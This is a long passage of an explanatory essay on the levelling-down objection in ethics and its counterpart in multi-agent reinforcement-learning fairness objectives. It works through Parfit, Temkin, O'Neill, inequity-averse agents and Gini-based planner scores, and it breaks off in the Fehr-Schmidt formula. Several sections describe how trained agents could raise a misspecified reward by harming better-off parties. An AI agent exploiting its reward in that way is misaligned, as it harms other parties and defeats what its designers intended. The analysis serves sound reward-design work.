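# Levelling down: when reward objectives that value equality pay for making the better-off worse off

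## Equality, priority and sufficiency, and how an agent is given a goal

Levelling down means reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off without making anyone better off. Suppose Anna sees well, Ben is partly blind, and no treatment can help him. If somebody damages Anna's eyes until she sees as badly as Ben does, the inequality between them is gone, but Ben's sight is unchanged.

Philosophers use cases like this to test the idea that equality is valuable in itself. The same case comes up in machine learning when designers train a program to keep the gaps between several parties small. The program can close a gap by giving more to whoever has less or by taking from whoever has more, and a score that measures only the size of the gap improves equally either way.

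### Outcomes as lists of levels

Both fields simplify an outcome to a list of levels, one for each party. If 90 stands for good sight and 30 for poor sight, the damage to Anna's eyes turns (90, 30) into (30, 30). The philosopher Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) uses figures like these, defined so that a rise from 9 to 10 benefits a person as much as a rise from 99 to 100. The levels therefore have to measure how well off people are (their health, say, or the length of their lives) and not what they own, since an extra hundred pounds usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Parfit also assumes that nobody in his examples deserves more than anybody else or has a prior claim to anything. Robert Nozick objected to this kind of exercise because, he argued, most goods already belong to somebody, and a list of levels leaves out how each person came by theirs.

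An outcome is Pareto-dominated when another outcome is better for someone and worse for no one. Here (90, 30) dominates (30, 30), because Anna does better and Ben does no worse. Levelling down always produces a dominated outcome, since the situation before the damage dominates the one after it. But not every dominated outcome comes from levelling down. Destroying what remains of Ben's sight would also produce one, (90, 0), but it would widen the gap.

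Domination cannot rank (90, 30) against (50, 50), because Anna does better in the first and Ben in the second. Ranking them requires a social welfare function, which *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines as a rule that turns a list of individual levels into one score for the whole outcome. Such a rule might add up the levels or use only the lowest one.

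Whether a rule rewards levelling down depends largely on whether it is monotone, which *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats as the most basic requirement on a welfare function. A strictly monotone function gives a higher score whenever one party gains and no one loses. The sum is strictly monotone, so the damage to Anna's eyes lowers it from 120 to 60. A weakly monotone function guarantees only that the score never falls when someone gains and no one loses. The minimum is weakly monotone, and it stays at 30 after the damage, so hurting Anna neither raises nor lowers the score. A function that scores an outcome only by the negative of the gap between the parties is not monotone in either sense, and the same damage raises its score from −60 to 0.

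### Four views about distribution

Which function to use is partly a moral question. Telic egalitarians believe inequality is bad in itself, whatever its causes or effects, so an outcome is in one respect worse whenever some people are worse off than others. The widest version of this view applies even to people who never meet. It implies, in Parfit's example, that it is bad if Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than people today.

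Deontic egalitarians object to inequality as injustice, which they judge by how people have acted, so they don't object to an inequality that no one caused and no one can change. Suppose someone is about to hand out equal shares when a gust of wind scatters the goods unequally. A telic egalitarian has a reason to gather them up and start again, but some deontic egalitarians don't.

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, whatever others have. Parfit compares this with breathing at high altitude, which would be just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

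For sufficientarians, the main or only concern is that everyone reaches a threshold of having enough. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, gives the usual definition, on which it is valuable for people to have enough, and once they do, either no distributive demand remains or the reasons for helping them further change. Some sufficientarians give any benefit below the threshold, however small, priority over every benefit above it, while others only give benefits below the threshold extra weight.

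Priority is easy to mistake for equality. Thomas Nagel imagined a parent with one healthy child and one child with a painful handicap. Moving to the city would help the handicapped child, and moving to a suburb would help the healthy child more. Nagel called choosing the city egalitarian, because helping the worse-off child is more urgent. Parfit asks whether helping that child would be any less urgent if there were no healthier sibling. If it would be just as urgent, the gap between the children is not the reason to help, and the view is prioritarian.

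Parfit also compares three outcomes for a population in two halves: everyone at 150, a near-equal split of 199 and 200, and a wide split of 101 and 200. Someone who cared only about equality would rank 150 for everyone first, even though everyone is much better off in the near-equal split. A utilitarian, who cares only about the sum of benefits, would rank 150 for everyone last, since even the wide split has a slightly larger sum. Most telic egalitarians value both equality and the sum, and would rank 150 for everyone below the near-equal split but above the wide one.

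Prioritarians can reach the same order without mentioning gaps. Raising people from 101 to 150 is a slightly smaller benefit than keeping others at 200 instead of 150, but it goes to people at a lower level. A sufficientarian's ranking depends on the threshold. If it is 100, no one falls short in any of the three outcomes, and if it is 120, only the wide split leaves anyone without enough. Deontic egalitarians can't rank the outcomes from the figures alone, because they first need to know how each came about. So people with different principles will often make the same choice. Anna and Ben are a harder case, because Parfit argues that telic egalitarians must regard the damage to Anna's eyes as an improvement in one respect.

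O'Neill (2008), in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that the division into telic and deontic views leaves out people who think inequality is bad because it stigmatises those with low status, gives some people power over others, weakens self-respect and breeds servility. He calls this view non-intrinsic egalitarianism and finds it the most plausible kind. These reasons probably have little bearing on simulated agents that collect points in a game, since such agents have no self-respect to weaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) makes a related distinction between distributive egalitarians, who want people to have equal shares of some good, and relational egalitarians, who want people to live together without rank or domination. Levelling down is primarily a problem about shares.

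### Reward, policy and training

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, a numerical reward specifies the agent's goal. The environment returns a reward after each action, and the agent learns to collect more of it. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's policy as the rule it uses to select actions. For every state of the environment, the policy gives each possible action a probability.

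Training adjusts those probabilities. A new agent acts more or less at random. When an action leads to more reward than the agent would normally get from that state, the training algorithm makes the action more likely there, and less likely if it leads to less reward. The algorithm is designed to increase the return, which is the total reward that follows, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less.

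The algorithm has no access to the designer's intentions, so it strengthens whatever behavior raises the reward. If harming another party raises the reward, training will tend to make the agent more harmful.

That number can differ from the reward the environment gives. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes extrinsic reward from subjective reward. Extrinsic reward is what the environment gives an agent, which in the paper's games is 1 for each apple it collects. Subjective reward is what the agent learns from, after the designer has added further terms. Hughes and colleagues subtract one penalty when an agent has less than others and another when it has more, a preference economists call inequity aversion. An agent that picks an apple while it is ahead might therefore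 learn from a reward of 0.6 instead of 1. An agent that has fallen behind can improve its subjective reward without collecting any apples if the others end up with fewer.

### Why designers add a fairness term

Cleanup, one of the games in that paper, shows what the extra terms are for. Five agents share a field of apples, which grow only if a distant water supply is clean enough. Each round starts with too much waste in the water for any apples to grow. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent that leaves to clean loses time in the field while the others eat. Each agent therefore does best by staying in the field and leaving the cleaning to someone else, but if all five stay, none of them eats. Agents that learned only from their own apples failed to find a good outcome for the group. Learning to clean is also difficult because picking an apple brings an immediate reward, whereas neglecting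 the water reduces the supply of apples much later, and trial-and-error learning is poor at linking a reward to distant causes.

Hughes and colleagues give several reasons against giving every agent the group's total reward. Each agent would be rewarded for apples it had no part in producing, which makes it hard to learn which of its own actions helped, and the problem grows with the size of the group. In realistic settings, an agent may also have no access to everyone else's rewards, for instance because they are private.

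The total also has a moral problem, because it gives (100, 0) and (50, 50) the same score. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* therefore adds the requirement that moving a unit of reward from a better-off user to a worse-off one raises the score. Economists call this the Pigou-Dalton principle.

The Pigou-Dalton principle concerns transfers, which leave the total unchanged, so it does not by itself forbid waste. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* defines fairness as a combination of equity in the Pigou-Dalton sense, impartiality (treating equals equally) and efficiency. The argument for including efficiency is that withholding a gain from some users for the sake of equity is unfair when the gain would leave the others no worse off. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes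 the extreme case of levelling down that can result without efficiency, in which giving every user nothing counts as no worse than giving every user something, because both arrangements are impartial and equitable.

Designers can build a concern for fairness into a score for the whole group or into each agent's own reward. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists group scores calculated from every agent's expected return. These include the lowest return, the product of all the returns (Nash social welfare), and the generalised Gini function, a weighted sum that gives the lowest return the heaviest weight. Inequity aversion instead goes into each agent's own reward, and training never computes a group score. An agent with such a reward can increase it by harming another agent, even when the group as a whole ends up worse off.

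### Levelling down, lossy redistribution and punishment

Taking something from the better-off is not levelling down if somebody else gains from it. Parfit imagines a world in which people are born as twins, one sighted and one blind, and surgeons transplant an eye from each sighted newborn to the blind twin. He is inclined to think this policy justified. One might still object to forced surgery on newborns, but the policy is not levelling down, because the blind twins gain sight.

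The worse-off can also gain less than the better-off lose, which is lossy redistribution. In another of Parfit's examples, two halves of the world's population know nothing of each other. Either one half lives at 100 and the other at 200, or everyone lives at 140. Moving to equality gives the worse-off half 40 more and the better-off half 60 less, so the average drops from 150 to 140. Neither state dominates the other, and telic egalitarians and prioritarians can both prefer 140 for everyone. Someone who sees nothing good in damaging Anna's eyes can consistently accept this trade, and the argument is then about how large a loss the gain is worth.

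Punishment is harder to distinguish from levelling down because the two can look identical at first. In Harvest, another game that Hughes and colleagues built, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so an agent that strips a patch bare ruins it for everyone. Agents can fine one another with a beam that takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. Nobody gains immediately, but if the fine teaches the target to leave some apples unpicked, the whole group may have more to eat later, including the agent that was fined. Whether the fine leaves everyone worse off therefore depends on the period over which rewards are counted.

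The same researchers built a smaller game, Take apples, in which the better-off player has done nothing that a penalty could discourage. Two players sit in separate rooms, and the left-hand room has twice as many apples as the right-hand one. The player on the right can press a button that removes every apple the other player has not yet collected, but gets none of them. If the left-hand room has twenty apples and the right-hand room has ten, pressing the button after the left-hand player has collected ten leaves both players with ten. Pressing it at the start leaves the left-hand player with nothing, which reverses the gap instead of closing it.

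One way to classify a harmful act is to ask whether the agent would still have a reason for it if the target could never change its behaviour. A single fine in Harvest may both deter a neighbour and level it down. An agent with a penalty for being behind gains subjective reward as soon as a fine lowers a richer neighbour's reward, even if the agent does not foresee any effect on the neighbour's later behaviour. An experimenter cannot tell which purpose a fine serves just by watching the agent fire the beam, and so needs a setting like Take apples, where deterrence is impossible.

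## The levelling-down objection and the replies to it

In Take apples, the player who removes the other's apples gets nothing for it and teaches nobody anything. Parfit built his objection to telic egalitarianism on losses of this kind. The argument has few steps:

1. It is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others.
2. When something bad in itself disappears, the outcome becomes in one way better, however the disappearance came about.
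3. Levelling down makes inequality disappear.
4. So levelling down makes the outcome in one way better, even though it is worse for some people and better for no one.
5. But levelling down does not make the outcome better in any way.

The last two claims contradict each other, and Parfit offers the conflict as a reason to doubt that inequality is bad in itself.

In the lecture, the sighted lose their eyes and the blind gain nothing. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, uses a harsher case, in which some people see well, others are partly blind, and then everyone becomes completely blind. For Anna and Ben, that turns (90, 30) into (0, 0). Ben loses his remaining sight too, but a telic egalitarian must count the change as better in one way, because the two are now equal. In terms of equality alone, (0, 0) is as good as (90, 90), the result of curing Ben. To explain why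 (90, 90) is better, egalitarians need a second principle, such as that it is better if people are better off.

Egalitarians could say that they object only to unequal resources, so differences in eyesight don't count. Parfit replies that they must then see something good in a natural disaster that destroys the extra wealth of the rich and helps nobody, which he finds almost as implausible. The disaster is a better test than the blinding because people who object to blinding Anna may be reacting to the cruelty of the act. Nobody acts when an earthquake flattens the richer of two towns, so anyone who still objects must be rejecting the idea that the result is in one way better.

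Telic egalitarians can say that universal blindness would be in one way good and still call it a catastrophe, just as a patient can say that an operation was in one way bad, because it left a scar, and still be glad to have had it. For this reason, Parfit says that critics must claim there is nothing good about levelling down at all, since showing that it would be wrong isn't enough.

Parfit thinks the objection has considerable force but doesn't regard it as decisive. He writes that it is not absurd to claim that an outcome would be in one way better if everyone became equally badly off. The claim that levelling down is in no way better rests on how people react to the cases, so someone who sees a little good in universal blindness is not contradicting themselves.

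Deontic egalitarians seem to escape the objection because they don't claim that inequality makes an outcome worse. They can hold that Ben has a claim to be raised to Anna's level but no claim to have her brought down to his. However, they give up some judgments about cases where nobody has done anything wrong. In Parfit's example of a world whose two halves are unaware of each other, they can't say that inequality makes an outcome with one half at 100 and the other at 200 worse than one with everyone at 140.

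O'Neill doubts that every deontic view escapes the objection. He recasts it as a claim about action, that it would be absurd to have a reason to bring about equality when doing so makes everybody worse off. A duty to promote an equal distribution supplies such a reason, though a duty to treat people as equals need not. An agent trained to shrink gaps between people is much closer to having a duty to promote an equal distribution.

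### The moderate reply

Moderate egalitarians accept that levelling down always makes things better in one way, but insist that it always makes them worse all things considered. Some add that a moral theory should be judged only by its overall verdicts, and that theirs are unobjectionable.

Parfit answers that a theory can also be wrong about which facts count. Someone might condemn every murder but think it counts slightly in a murder's favor if the victim had red hair. We would accept all of this person's verdicts and still reject the theory. In Parfit's view, the moderate egalitarian makes the same kind of mistake by counting equality in favor of blinding everyone.

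O'Neill thinks the moderate reply is decisive, at least for pluralists who can explain why equality is valuable, because what is better for reasons of equality need not be better overall. He also argues that the objection has no force of its own. If there are good independent grounds for thinking that inequality is bad in itself, pluralism is enough to answer the objection. If we find the objection compelling, we have only discovered that we never had such grounds.

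This seems a bit too quick, because one could say the same of any counterexample to a moral principle, and counterexamples are one of the main ways to find out whether a principle has good grounds. But O'Neill is right that the argument ultimately depends on the positive case for equality. If we can convincingly explain why inequality is bad in itself, an odd-looking implication is easier to accept.

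Another defence is that outcomes can be better without being better for anyone. It may be better if wrongdoers get the punishment they deserve, or if people keep their promises, even when nobody benefits. Parfit grants this and says that his objection never depended on denying it. He also suggests why equality looked attractive. People who wanted wealth spread more evenly may have wanted it to go to the badly off, and then wrongly described this as a concern about gaps.

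### Temkin and the Slogan

The philosopher Larry Temkin has done most to defend the view that Parfit attacks. In *Egalitarianism Defended* (2003), he argues that the concern for equality is the part of a concern for fairness that deals with how people fare relative to others. On his view, inequality is bad when people are worse off through no fault or choice of their own. Deserved inequalities are not bad, and neither is the fact that the world contains more roaches than whales. Ben did nothing to deserve his poor sight, so on this account the gap between him and Anna is bad because it is unfair.

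In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin argues that levelling down looks pointless because of a principle he calls the Slogan: one situation can't be worse or better than another if there is nobody for whom it is worse or better. The Slogan threatens telic egalitarianism only if it is read strictly, to mean that a situation can't be better *in any respect* unless it is better for someone in some respect. Pluralists already accept the weaker reading, which applies only to whether a situation is better or worse overall. Temkin finds the same idea behind economists' belief that it is irrational to pass up a change that helps some people and hurts no one.

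He then looks for cases in which the Slogan fails, including a version of Parfit's Non-Identity Problem. A generation can have children at once and use up its natural resources, or it can wait a few years and conserve them. The first policy, living for today, is better for the parents. Their children will fare worse than the children they would have had by waiting, but those later children would be different people, conceived from different eggs and sperm. The children who exist can't complain, since they would never have been born under the other policy, and children who never exist can't be harmed. Living for today is therefore worse for nobody, yet most people still think it's the worse policy.

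Some defenders of the objection give up the Slogan and adopt what Temkin calls a wide person-affecting principle. He names the political philosopher Nils Holtug as one of them. The wide principle compares outcomes by how well people fare in each, whoever they turn out to be. On this principle, the policy under which the children come later is better, because they fare better than the children who would come sooner. Universal blindness is still in no way better, since the people in it fare worse in every way.

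Temkin aims his other case at both principles. He describes two afterlives. In the first, saints and sinners both get what they deserve. In the second, the saints are just as well off, but the sinners do better than the saints. Nobody is worse off in the second afterlife, and some are better off. If it is still bad in one respect that mass murderers fare better than saints, then an outcome can be worse in a respect that is not a loss to anyone.

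The philosopher John Broome tried to defend the view that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. He argued that the second afterlife is bad for the saints because suffering an injustice is bad for the person who suffers it. Temkin replies that he doubts the saints' lives would go worse, since they might live in a separate heaven and never hear about the sinners, or might hear about them and be pleased. He also removes the saints from the example, leaving only sinners who fare better than even saints would deserve to. If that is unjust, the injustice can hardly be bad for anyone, because the sinners are the only people left and they gain from it.

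Broome denies that it is unjust. He says that desert determines only how people should fare relative to one another, and with no saints there is nothing to compare. Temkin responds that desert must also be partly absolute. On a purely relative view, everyone having a wretched life would be as just as everyone having a wonderful one, provided that decent citizens stayed proportionately ahead of thugs.

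Parfit replies that he doesn't need the Slogan. A person can believe that desert or promise-keeping makes outcomes better without benefiting anyone, and still be unable to believe that universal blindness makes them better.

Temkin finds this hard to understand. Without the Slogan, he says, the critic is only insisting that equality has no value when it helps nobody, and "an insistent denial hardly constitutes an argument". He accepts that a world in which only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world in which everyone is, because it is less fair. He still would not blind anyone: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." Other ideals also look terrible when people pursue nothing else. Someone who cared only about justice would refuse to lock up an innocent man for five minutes to save a million lives, but few would conclude from this that justice has no value.

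That comparison helps against critics who say that equality leads to monstrous acts, but it does little against Parfit. Most of us feel that locking up the innocent man wrongs him, even if that wrong is small next to a million deaths. Parfit claims that we lose nothing comparable when we leave Anna's eyes alone.

I think Temkin's afterlife example of the saints and sinners defeats the most general argument against telic egalitarianism. But it doesn't show that equality is valuable in itself, because the example is about desert, and Anna did nothing to deserve losing her sight. So the two sides are left with their opposite reactions to the original case.

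### Inequality that nobody knows about

Egalitarians can also accept the Slogan and say that inequality is bad *for the people who are worse off*. Levelling down would then be better for them in one respect, even when the gap causes no envy or shame.

To support telic egalitarianism, the claim that inequality is bad for the worse off has to hold even where inequality has no effects. Parfit therefore tests the claim on people living on opposite sides of the Atlantic before anyone had crossed it. If people in America were better off, the claim implies that this was bad for Europeans who had no idea that America existed. It also implies that a plague in America would have improved European lives without changing anything a European ate, felt or knew. Parfit thinks this is a mistake about what makes a life go well.

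Whether it's a mistake depends on the theory of well-being, and Temkin discusses the main theories in connection with the Slogan. If only conscious experience is good or bad for a person, a gap people don't know about can't hurt them. If well-being is the fulfilment of one's desires, a gap can hurt a European who deeply wants the world to be equal, but then the harm depends on who happens to have that desire. On the remaining theory, some things are good for us whether or not we want or notice them. Egalitarians may include equality among those things, but they need an argument for including it, and the claim that inequality is bad for the worse-off was supposed to be that argument.

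Parfit adds that the reply wouldn't settle the matter even if it were true. Universal blindness might be better for Ben in terms of equality, but he would also lose what was left of his sight. We would still have to believe that when Ben went blind, he benefited from Anna going blind too.

Inequality is bad for an inequity-averse agent by stipulation, because the designer wrote a penalty for being behind into its reward. A plague that harms better-off agents across the ocean shrinks that penalty and so raises the agent's subjective reward, while its extrinsic reward stays the same.

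### Counting equality only when someone gains

In Temkin's most persuasive example of comparative fairness, someone benefits. In *Egalitarianism Defended*, he imagines two daughters, Andrea and Becky, who both have splendid lives. Andrea's life is slightly better in every way that matters, and she is also lucky in trivial things. She finds a $20 bill on every weekly walk, while Becky never finds one. Temkin says that if he were out walking with both of them, he would cover a bill with his foot until Andrea had passed and then let Becky find it.

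Temkin thinks the reason to favor Becky also depends on how well off everyone else is. It is weaker if both sisters are far better off than the rest of humanity, and stronger if Becky is the worst-off person alive and Andrea the best-off. A prioritarian must say that Becky's find matters equally in both situations, since her absolute level is the same. Temkin takes this difference as evidence that comparisons matter in themselves. In *Equality, priority or what?* (2003), he likewise argues that prioritarianism is no substitute for egalitarianism.

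Someone can share this reaction and still see nothing good in levelling down, because Becky benefits by getting the $20. On this basis, conditional egalitarians hold that equality is valuable in itself, but only where at least one person benefits from it. On their view, damaging Anna's eyes would do no good, though giving one of them to a blind person might do a lot. Parfit mentions a related deontic view, on which we have a reason to remove an inequality only when, and only because, doing so benefits the people who are worse off.

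O'Neill calls a deontic view that permits levelling up but never levelling down "very peculiar", and egalitarian only in a weakened sense. In *A Note on Conditional Egalitarianism* (2007), Holtug argues that conditional egalitarianism is not a plausible way to avoid the objection, because it fails to meet the concerns that make the objection persuasive.

In a move from (90, 30) to (30, 31), Anna loses 60 and Ben gains 1. Because Ben gains something, the condition is met, and the narrowing of the gap from 60 to 1 counts in full. Had the move ended at (30, 30), closing the gap would have counted for nothing. Ben's extra unit is much too small to explain this difference. Anyone who thought levelling down pointless because it benefited no one ought to find the move to (30, 31) almost equally pointless.

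The condition can also make it impossible to rank outcomes consistently. Suppose we compare outcomes by adding up the levels and subtracting twice the gap, but ignore the gap whenever nobody is better off in the more equal outcome.

- (90, 30) beats (30, 30). Nobody is better off at (30, 30), so only the totals count, and they are 120 and 60.
- (30, 30) beats (29, 31). The totals are the same, (30, 30) is more equal, and Anna is better off there.
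- (29, 31) beats (90, 30). Ben is better off by 1, so the gap counts. The total is 60 lower, but the gap is 58 smaller, and doubling that gives 116.

Each of the three outcomes beats one of the others and loses to the other. A reward function assigns each outcome a single number, so it can't reproduce this circular ranking. A designer could avoid the circle by comparing every outcome with one fixed starting point, but an agent that starts at (90, 30) could then earn the whole equality bonus by making Anna much worse off and Ben slightly better off. Giving the gap a small enough weight also breaks the circle, but levelling down would then lower the total even without the condition, which makes the condition unnecessary.

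### Domination, stigma and servility

O'Neill's own reply is to adopt a non-intrinsic view, on which inequality is bad because it damages relations between people. He does not defend the claim that inequality is bad in itself, which he regards as merely arithmetical and sees no good reason to accept.

O'Neill compares a society in which half the people are at 100 and half at 150 with one in which everyone is at 99. The first might be affluent and class-ridden, and the second classless. He thinks that moving everyone to 99 would be better in one way, because it would end the servility and exploitation, and that there is nothing mysterious about this.

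How convincing this is depends on who gains what, and he distinguishes three situations:

- In the weaker version of the objection, many people gain self-respect or freedom from domination but lose more in other ways, so that each is worse off on balance. It is easy to see something good here.
- In the starker version, nobody gains in any respect at all. O'Neill finds this hard even to imagine. If it did happen, he says, relations between equals could still have a value that isn't a benefit to any particular person.
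- In the starkest version, half the people are at 150 and half at 100, and then everyone drops to 75. Instead of one class oppressing the other, the two groups take turns, and there is more cruelty and servility than before.

O'Neill agrees with the critics that in the starkest case the change is in no way an improvement. A telic egalitarian would have to find some good in it because the levels are equal, a position O'Neill calls quite unintelligible.

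O'Neill thinks such cases are rare because of what he calls a deep social fact, that reductions in inequality almost always improve relations between people and that those relations seldom improve much without them. He says this is plausible but offers no data for it. It probably holds better for some ways of reducing inequality than for others. A famine that ruins landlords and tenants alike may leave the tenants as dependent on the landlords as before. His answer to the starker version relies on value that isn't value for anyone, so he, like Temkin, needs the Slogan to be false.

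His view also applies less to people who never meet. If nobody has crossed the Atlantic, people on one side cannot dominate or stigmatise people on the other, and O'Neill concludes that equality gives us no reason to prefer equal levels. The two players of Take apples are in much the same position, since they are in separate rooms. A designer who accepted O'Neill's account would want to measure domination, and would use the gap in apples only where it was a good indicator of domination.

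### Putting a weight on equality

A reward function doesn't keep what is good "in one way" separate, because the algorithm adds the terms together and trains on the sum. About the simplest score that values both equality and well-being is the total of the levels minus a weight times the gap. With a weight of one half, damaging Anna's eyes lowers the score from 90 to 60. With a weight of 2, the same damage raises it from 0 to 60. Both scores are pluralist, but only the first gives the agent a reason not to damage her eyes.

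So a designer can't rule out levelling down just by caring about other things besides equality. Moderate egalitarians hold that levelling down is never better all things considered, but not all pluralist philosophers agree. O'Neill allows that ending servility might matter so much that 99 for everyone would be better overall than 100 for half and 150 for the rest.

Temkin partly agrees. He discusses Roger Crisp's example in which we can give bottles of fine wine either to ten rich people, raising them from 80 to 82, or to ten thousand super-rich people, raising them from 90 to 92. Even if the resources could not go to the needy instead, Temkin thinks it would be in one way bad to give more luxuries to the fortunate while others struggle to survive, and he is inclined to think that giving out no wine would be better overall. That option takes nothing from anyone, but it is still Pareto-dominated.

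Parfit warns that pluralists have no principled way to decide how much equality should count against well-being. They can only say that a particular trade-off seems right. He asks them to compare an outcome in which everyone is at 150 with one in which half are at 200 and half are at some lower level N. He expects them to find the choice hard when N is between about 120 and 150.

A designer still has to choose a weight. If each half of the population counts as one party, somebody who is indifferent when N is 120 has in effect picked a weight of one quarter, because the total of 320 minus a quarter of the gap of 80 equals 300, the total when everyone gets 150. Somebody who still preferred 150 for everyone when N was 160 would need a weight above 1.5, and would be choosing an outcome that is worse for both halves. A pluralist objective is therefore safe only if its weight on equality stays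 below a limit, which depends on how the designer measures the gap and on how many parties there are. Even below that limit, the equality term still favors the damage. With a weight of one half, it rises by 30 when Anna loses her sight, and the agent holds back only because the total falls by 60.

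## Which equality objectives pay for destruction

An objective puts too much weight on equality if its score falls when the best-off party's level rises and everyone else's stays the same. Such an objective is not monotone. The reverse change raises the score, so someone can earn a reward by taking from the best-off party and giving to nobody. The test uses the best-off party because each of the measures below penalises a gain most heavily at the top.

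Suppose one party has 10 and another has 4, and somebody destroys 6 of the better-off party's 10, leaving both with 4. The score already applied to Anna and Ben, which is simpler than those designers usually use, is the total minus a weight times the gap. It is 14 minus 6 times the weight before the destruction and 8 after, so destruction raises the score when the weight exceeds 1.

### Subtracting the variance

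Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. At (10, 4) the mean is 7 and both parties are 3 away from it, so the variance is 9. At (4, 4) the mean is 4 and the variance is 0. If the score is the mean minus λ times the variance, (10, 4) scores 7 − 9λ and (4, 4) scores 4, so (4, 4) scores higher whenever λ exceeds 1/3.

Small changes cause trouble sooner. With n parties, raising one party's level by a tiny amount raises the mean by 1/n of that amount. It also raises the variance by 2/n of that amount times the party's distance above the mean. The net effect on the score is proportional to

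1 − 2λ × (the party's level − the mean),

which turns negative once the party is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. At (10, 4) the better-off party is 3 above the mean, so the test fails as soon as λ exceeds 1/6, half the weight at which dropping all the way to (4, 4) pays.

When λ is 1/4, an agent would gain by destroying 2 of the better-off party's 10 and stopping there, because (10, 4) scores 4.75 and (8, 4) scores 5. A designer who compared only (10, 4) with (4, 4) would miss this incentive, because (4, 4) scores only 4.

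No positive λ rules out levelling down in every possible outcome, because someone can always be far enough above the mean that lowering their level raises the score. With λ at 0.01, this happens once they are more than 50 above the mean. The limit on λ also depends on the units. If the levels are in pounds and the designer switches to pence, (10, 4) and (4, 4) become (1000, 400) and (400, 400), and the levelled-down outcome scores higher once λ exceeds 1/300 instead of 1/3.

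Subtracting λ times the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, solves the problem of units. The score at (10, 4) is then 7 − 3λ, and making the better-off party worse off raises the score only if λ is above 1, whether amounts are in pounds or pence. This limit shrinks as the group grows, because one rich party among n can be as many as √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean. With 101 parties, destruction raises the score in the most unequal case if λ is above 0.1.

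### Multiplying by one minus the Gini

The Gini coefficient also avoids the problem of units. It adds up the gaps between all pairs of parties, counting each pair twice, and divides the sum by 2n times the total, where n is the number of parties. The result is 12/56, or about 0.21, for (10, 4) and 0 for (4, 4).

A common score is the mean times (1 − λ × Gini). It gives 7 − 1.5λ for (10, 4) and 4 for (4, 4), so destroying the richer party's extra 6 raises the score when λ exceeds 2. Amiel and Cowell (1997), in *Inequality, Welfare and Monotonicity*, write the Gini in a form that explains this threshold. They rank the parties from 1 for the poorest to n for the richest, multiply each party's share of the total by (2 × rank − n − 1)/n, and add up the results. The poorest parties get negative weights and the richest gets the largest, (n − 1)/n.

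Substituting that form into the score gives each party's level a weight proportional to 1 minus λ times its rank weight. For the richest party this is 1 − λ(n − 1)/n, which is negative when λ exceeds n/(n − 1). This limit is 2 for two parties, 4/3 for four, and barely above 1 for a thousand. When λ is 1, the score passes the test for any group size.

Amiel and Cowell also give a condition for any score that depends only on the mean and the Gini. In a large population, if the richest person alone gains enough to raise the mean by 1 percent, then 1 minus the Gini falls by about 1 percent. A score passes if only a larger fall in 1 minus the Gini would cancel the rise in the mean.

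Chipman and Dagum's published index, which is the mean times (1 − Gini)/(1 + Gini), fails this condition. Amiel and Cowell apply it to three people with incomes of 3500, 4000 and 4500, and the index is 3579. When the richest person's income rises to 4600 and the others' stay the same, the index drops to 3572. The pair used here does not reveal the fault, because the index is about 4.5 for (10, 4) and 4 for (4, 4). A designer therefore has to test with as many parties as the objective will cover.

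Amiel and Cowell mention that not everyone accepts monotonicity as a principle of welfare. A telic egalitarian who gives equality enough weight would reject it and might see no fault in Chipman and Dagum's index.

### The AI Economist's score

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, built a simulated economy in which agents gather wood and stone, trade, and earn coins by building houses. A separate program, the planner, sets income tax rates. The main score for training the planner is equality times productivity, with N standing for the number of agents:

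- Equality is 1 − Gini × N/(N − 1).
- Productivity is the sum of everyone's coins.

The Gini among N agents can't exceed (N − 1)/N, which it reaches when one agent owns everything, so multiplying it by N/(N − 1) makes equality run from 0 to 1. But N/(N − 1) is also exactly the limit from the last section, so any larger factor would make the score reward destruction.

At (10, 4), equality is 4/7 and productivity is 14, so their product is 8. At (4, 4), equality is 1 and productivity is 8, so the product is again 8. An extra coin for the richest agent raises productivity but lowers equality just enough to cancel the gain.

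The score multiplies out to a weighted sum of the agents' coins. With four agents, each coin counts for 2 if the poorest agent has it, 4/3 if the second poorest does, 2/3 if the third poorest does, and nothing if the richest does. With two agents, the score is twice the lower level. So the richest agent's coins add nothing to the score, even though productivity is one of its factors and the richest agent is often the most productive. The score is weakly but not strictly monotone, because destroying the richest agent's coins until that agent was level with the second richest would not change it.

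A planner trained on this score still has a reason not to waste those coins. If it takes one coin from the richest agent and shares it equally among everyone, the score rises by 1. With two agents, (10, 4) becomes (9.5, 4.5), and the score goes from 8 to 9.

In a second paper with the main title *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) kept this formula and also trained planners on a score they call utilitarian. The score averages the agents' utilities, weighting each agent in inverse proportion to its income. An agent's utility grows more slowly than its number of coins, roughly as coins to the power 0.77, and falls with labour.

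This second score can fail the test outright. Suppose there are no taxes or labour, and one agent has 4 coins while the other has 50. The score is about 4.15. If the richer agent's coins double to 100, the score falls to about 4.06. The richer agent's utility rises, but weight shifts from it to the agent with 4 coins, whose utility is much lower. The failure appears only when the gap is large. When one agent has 10 coins and the other has 4, the score is still well above its value when both have 4.

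### The Fehr-Schmidt formula

The scores so far rank whole outcomes. Inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues added to their agents' rewards, is a formula for one party's utility. It comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, a 1999 paper by two economists who wanted to explain why people share and punish in some experiments and act selfishly in others. For party i in a group of n, the utility is

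U_i = x_i − [α_i/(n − 1)] × Σ max(x_j − x_i, 0) − [β_i/(n − 1)] × Σ max(x_i − x_j, 0),

where each Σ adds up the results for every other party j.

- The first term, x_i, is the party's own payoff.
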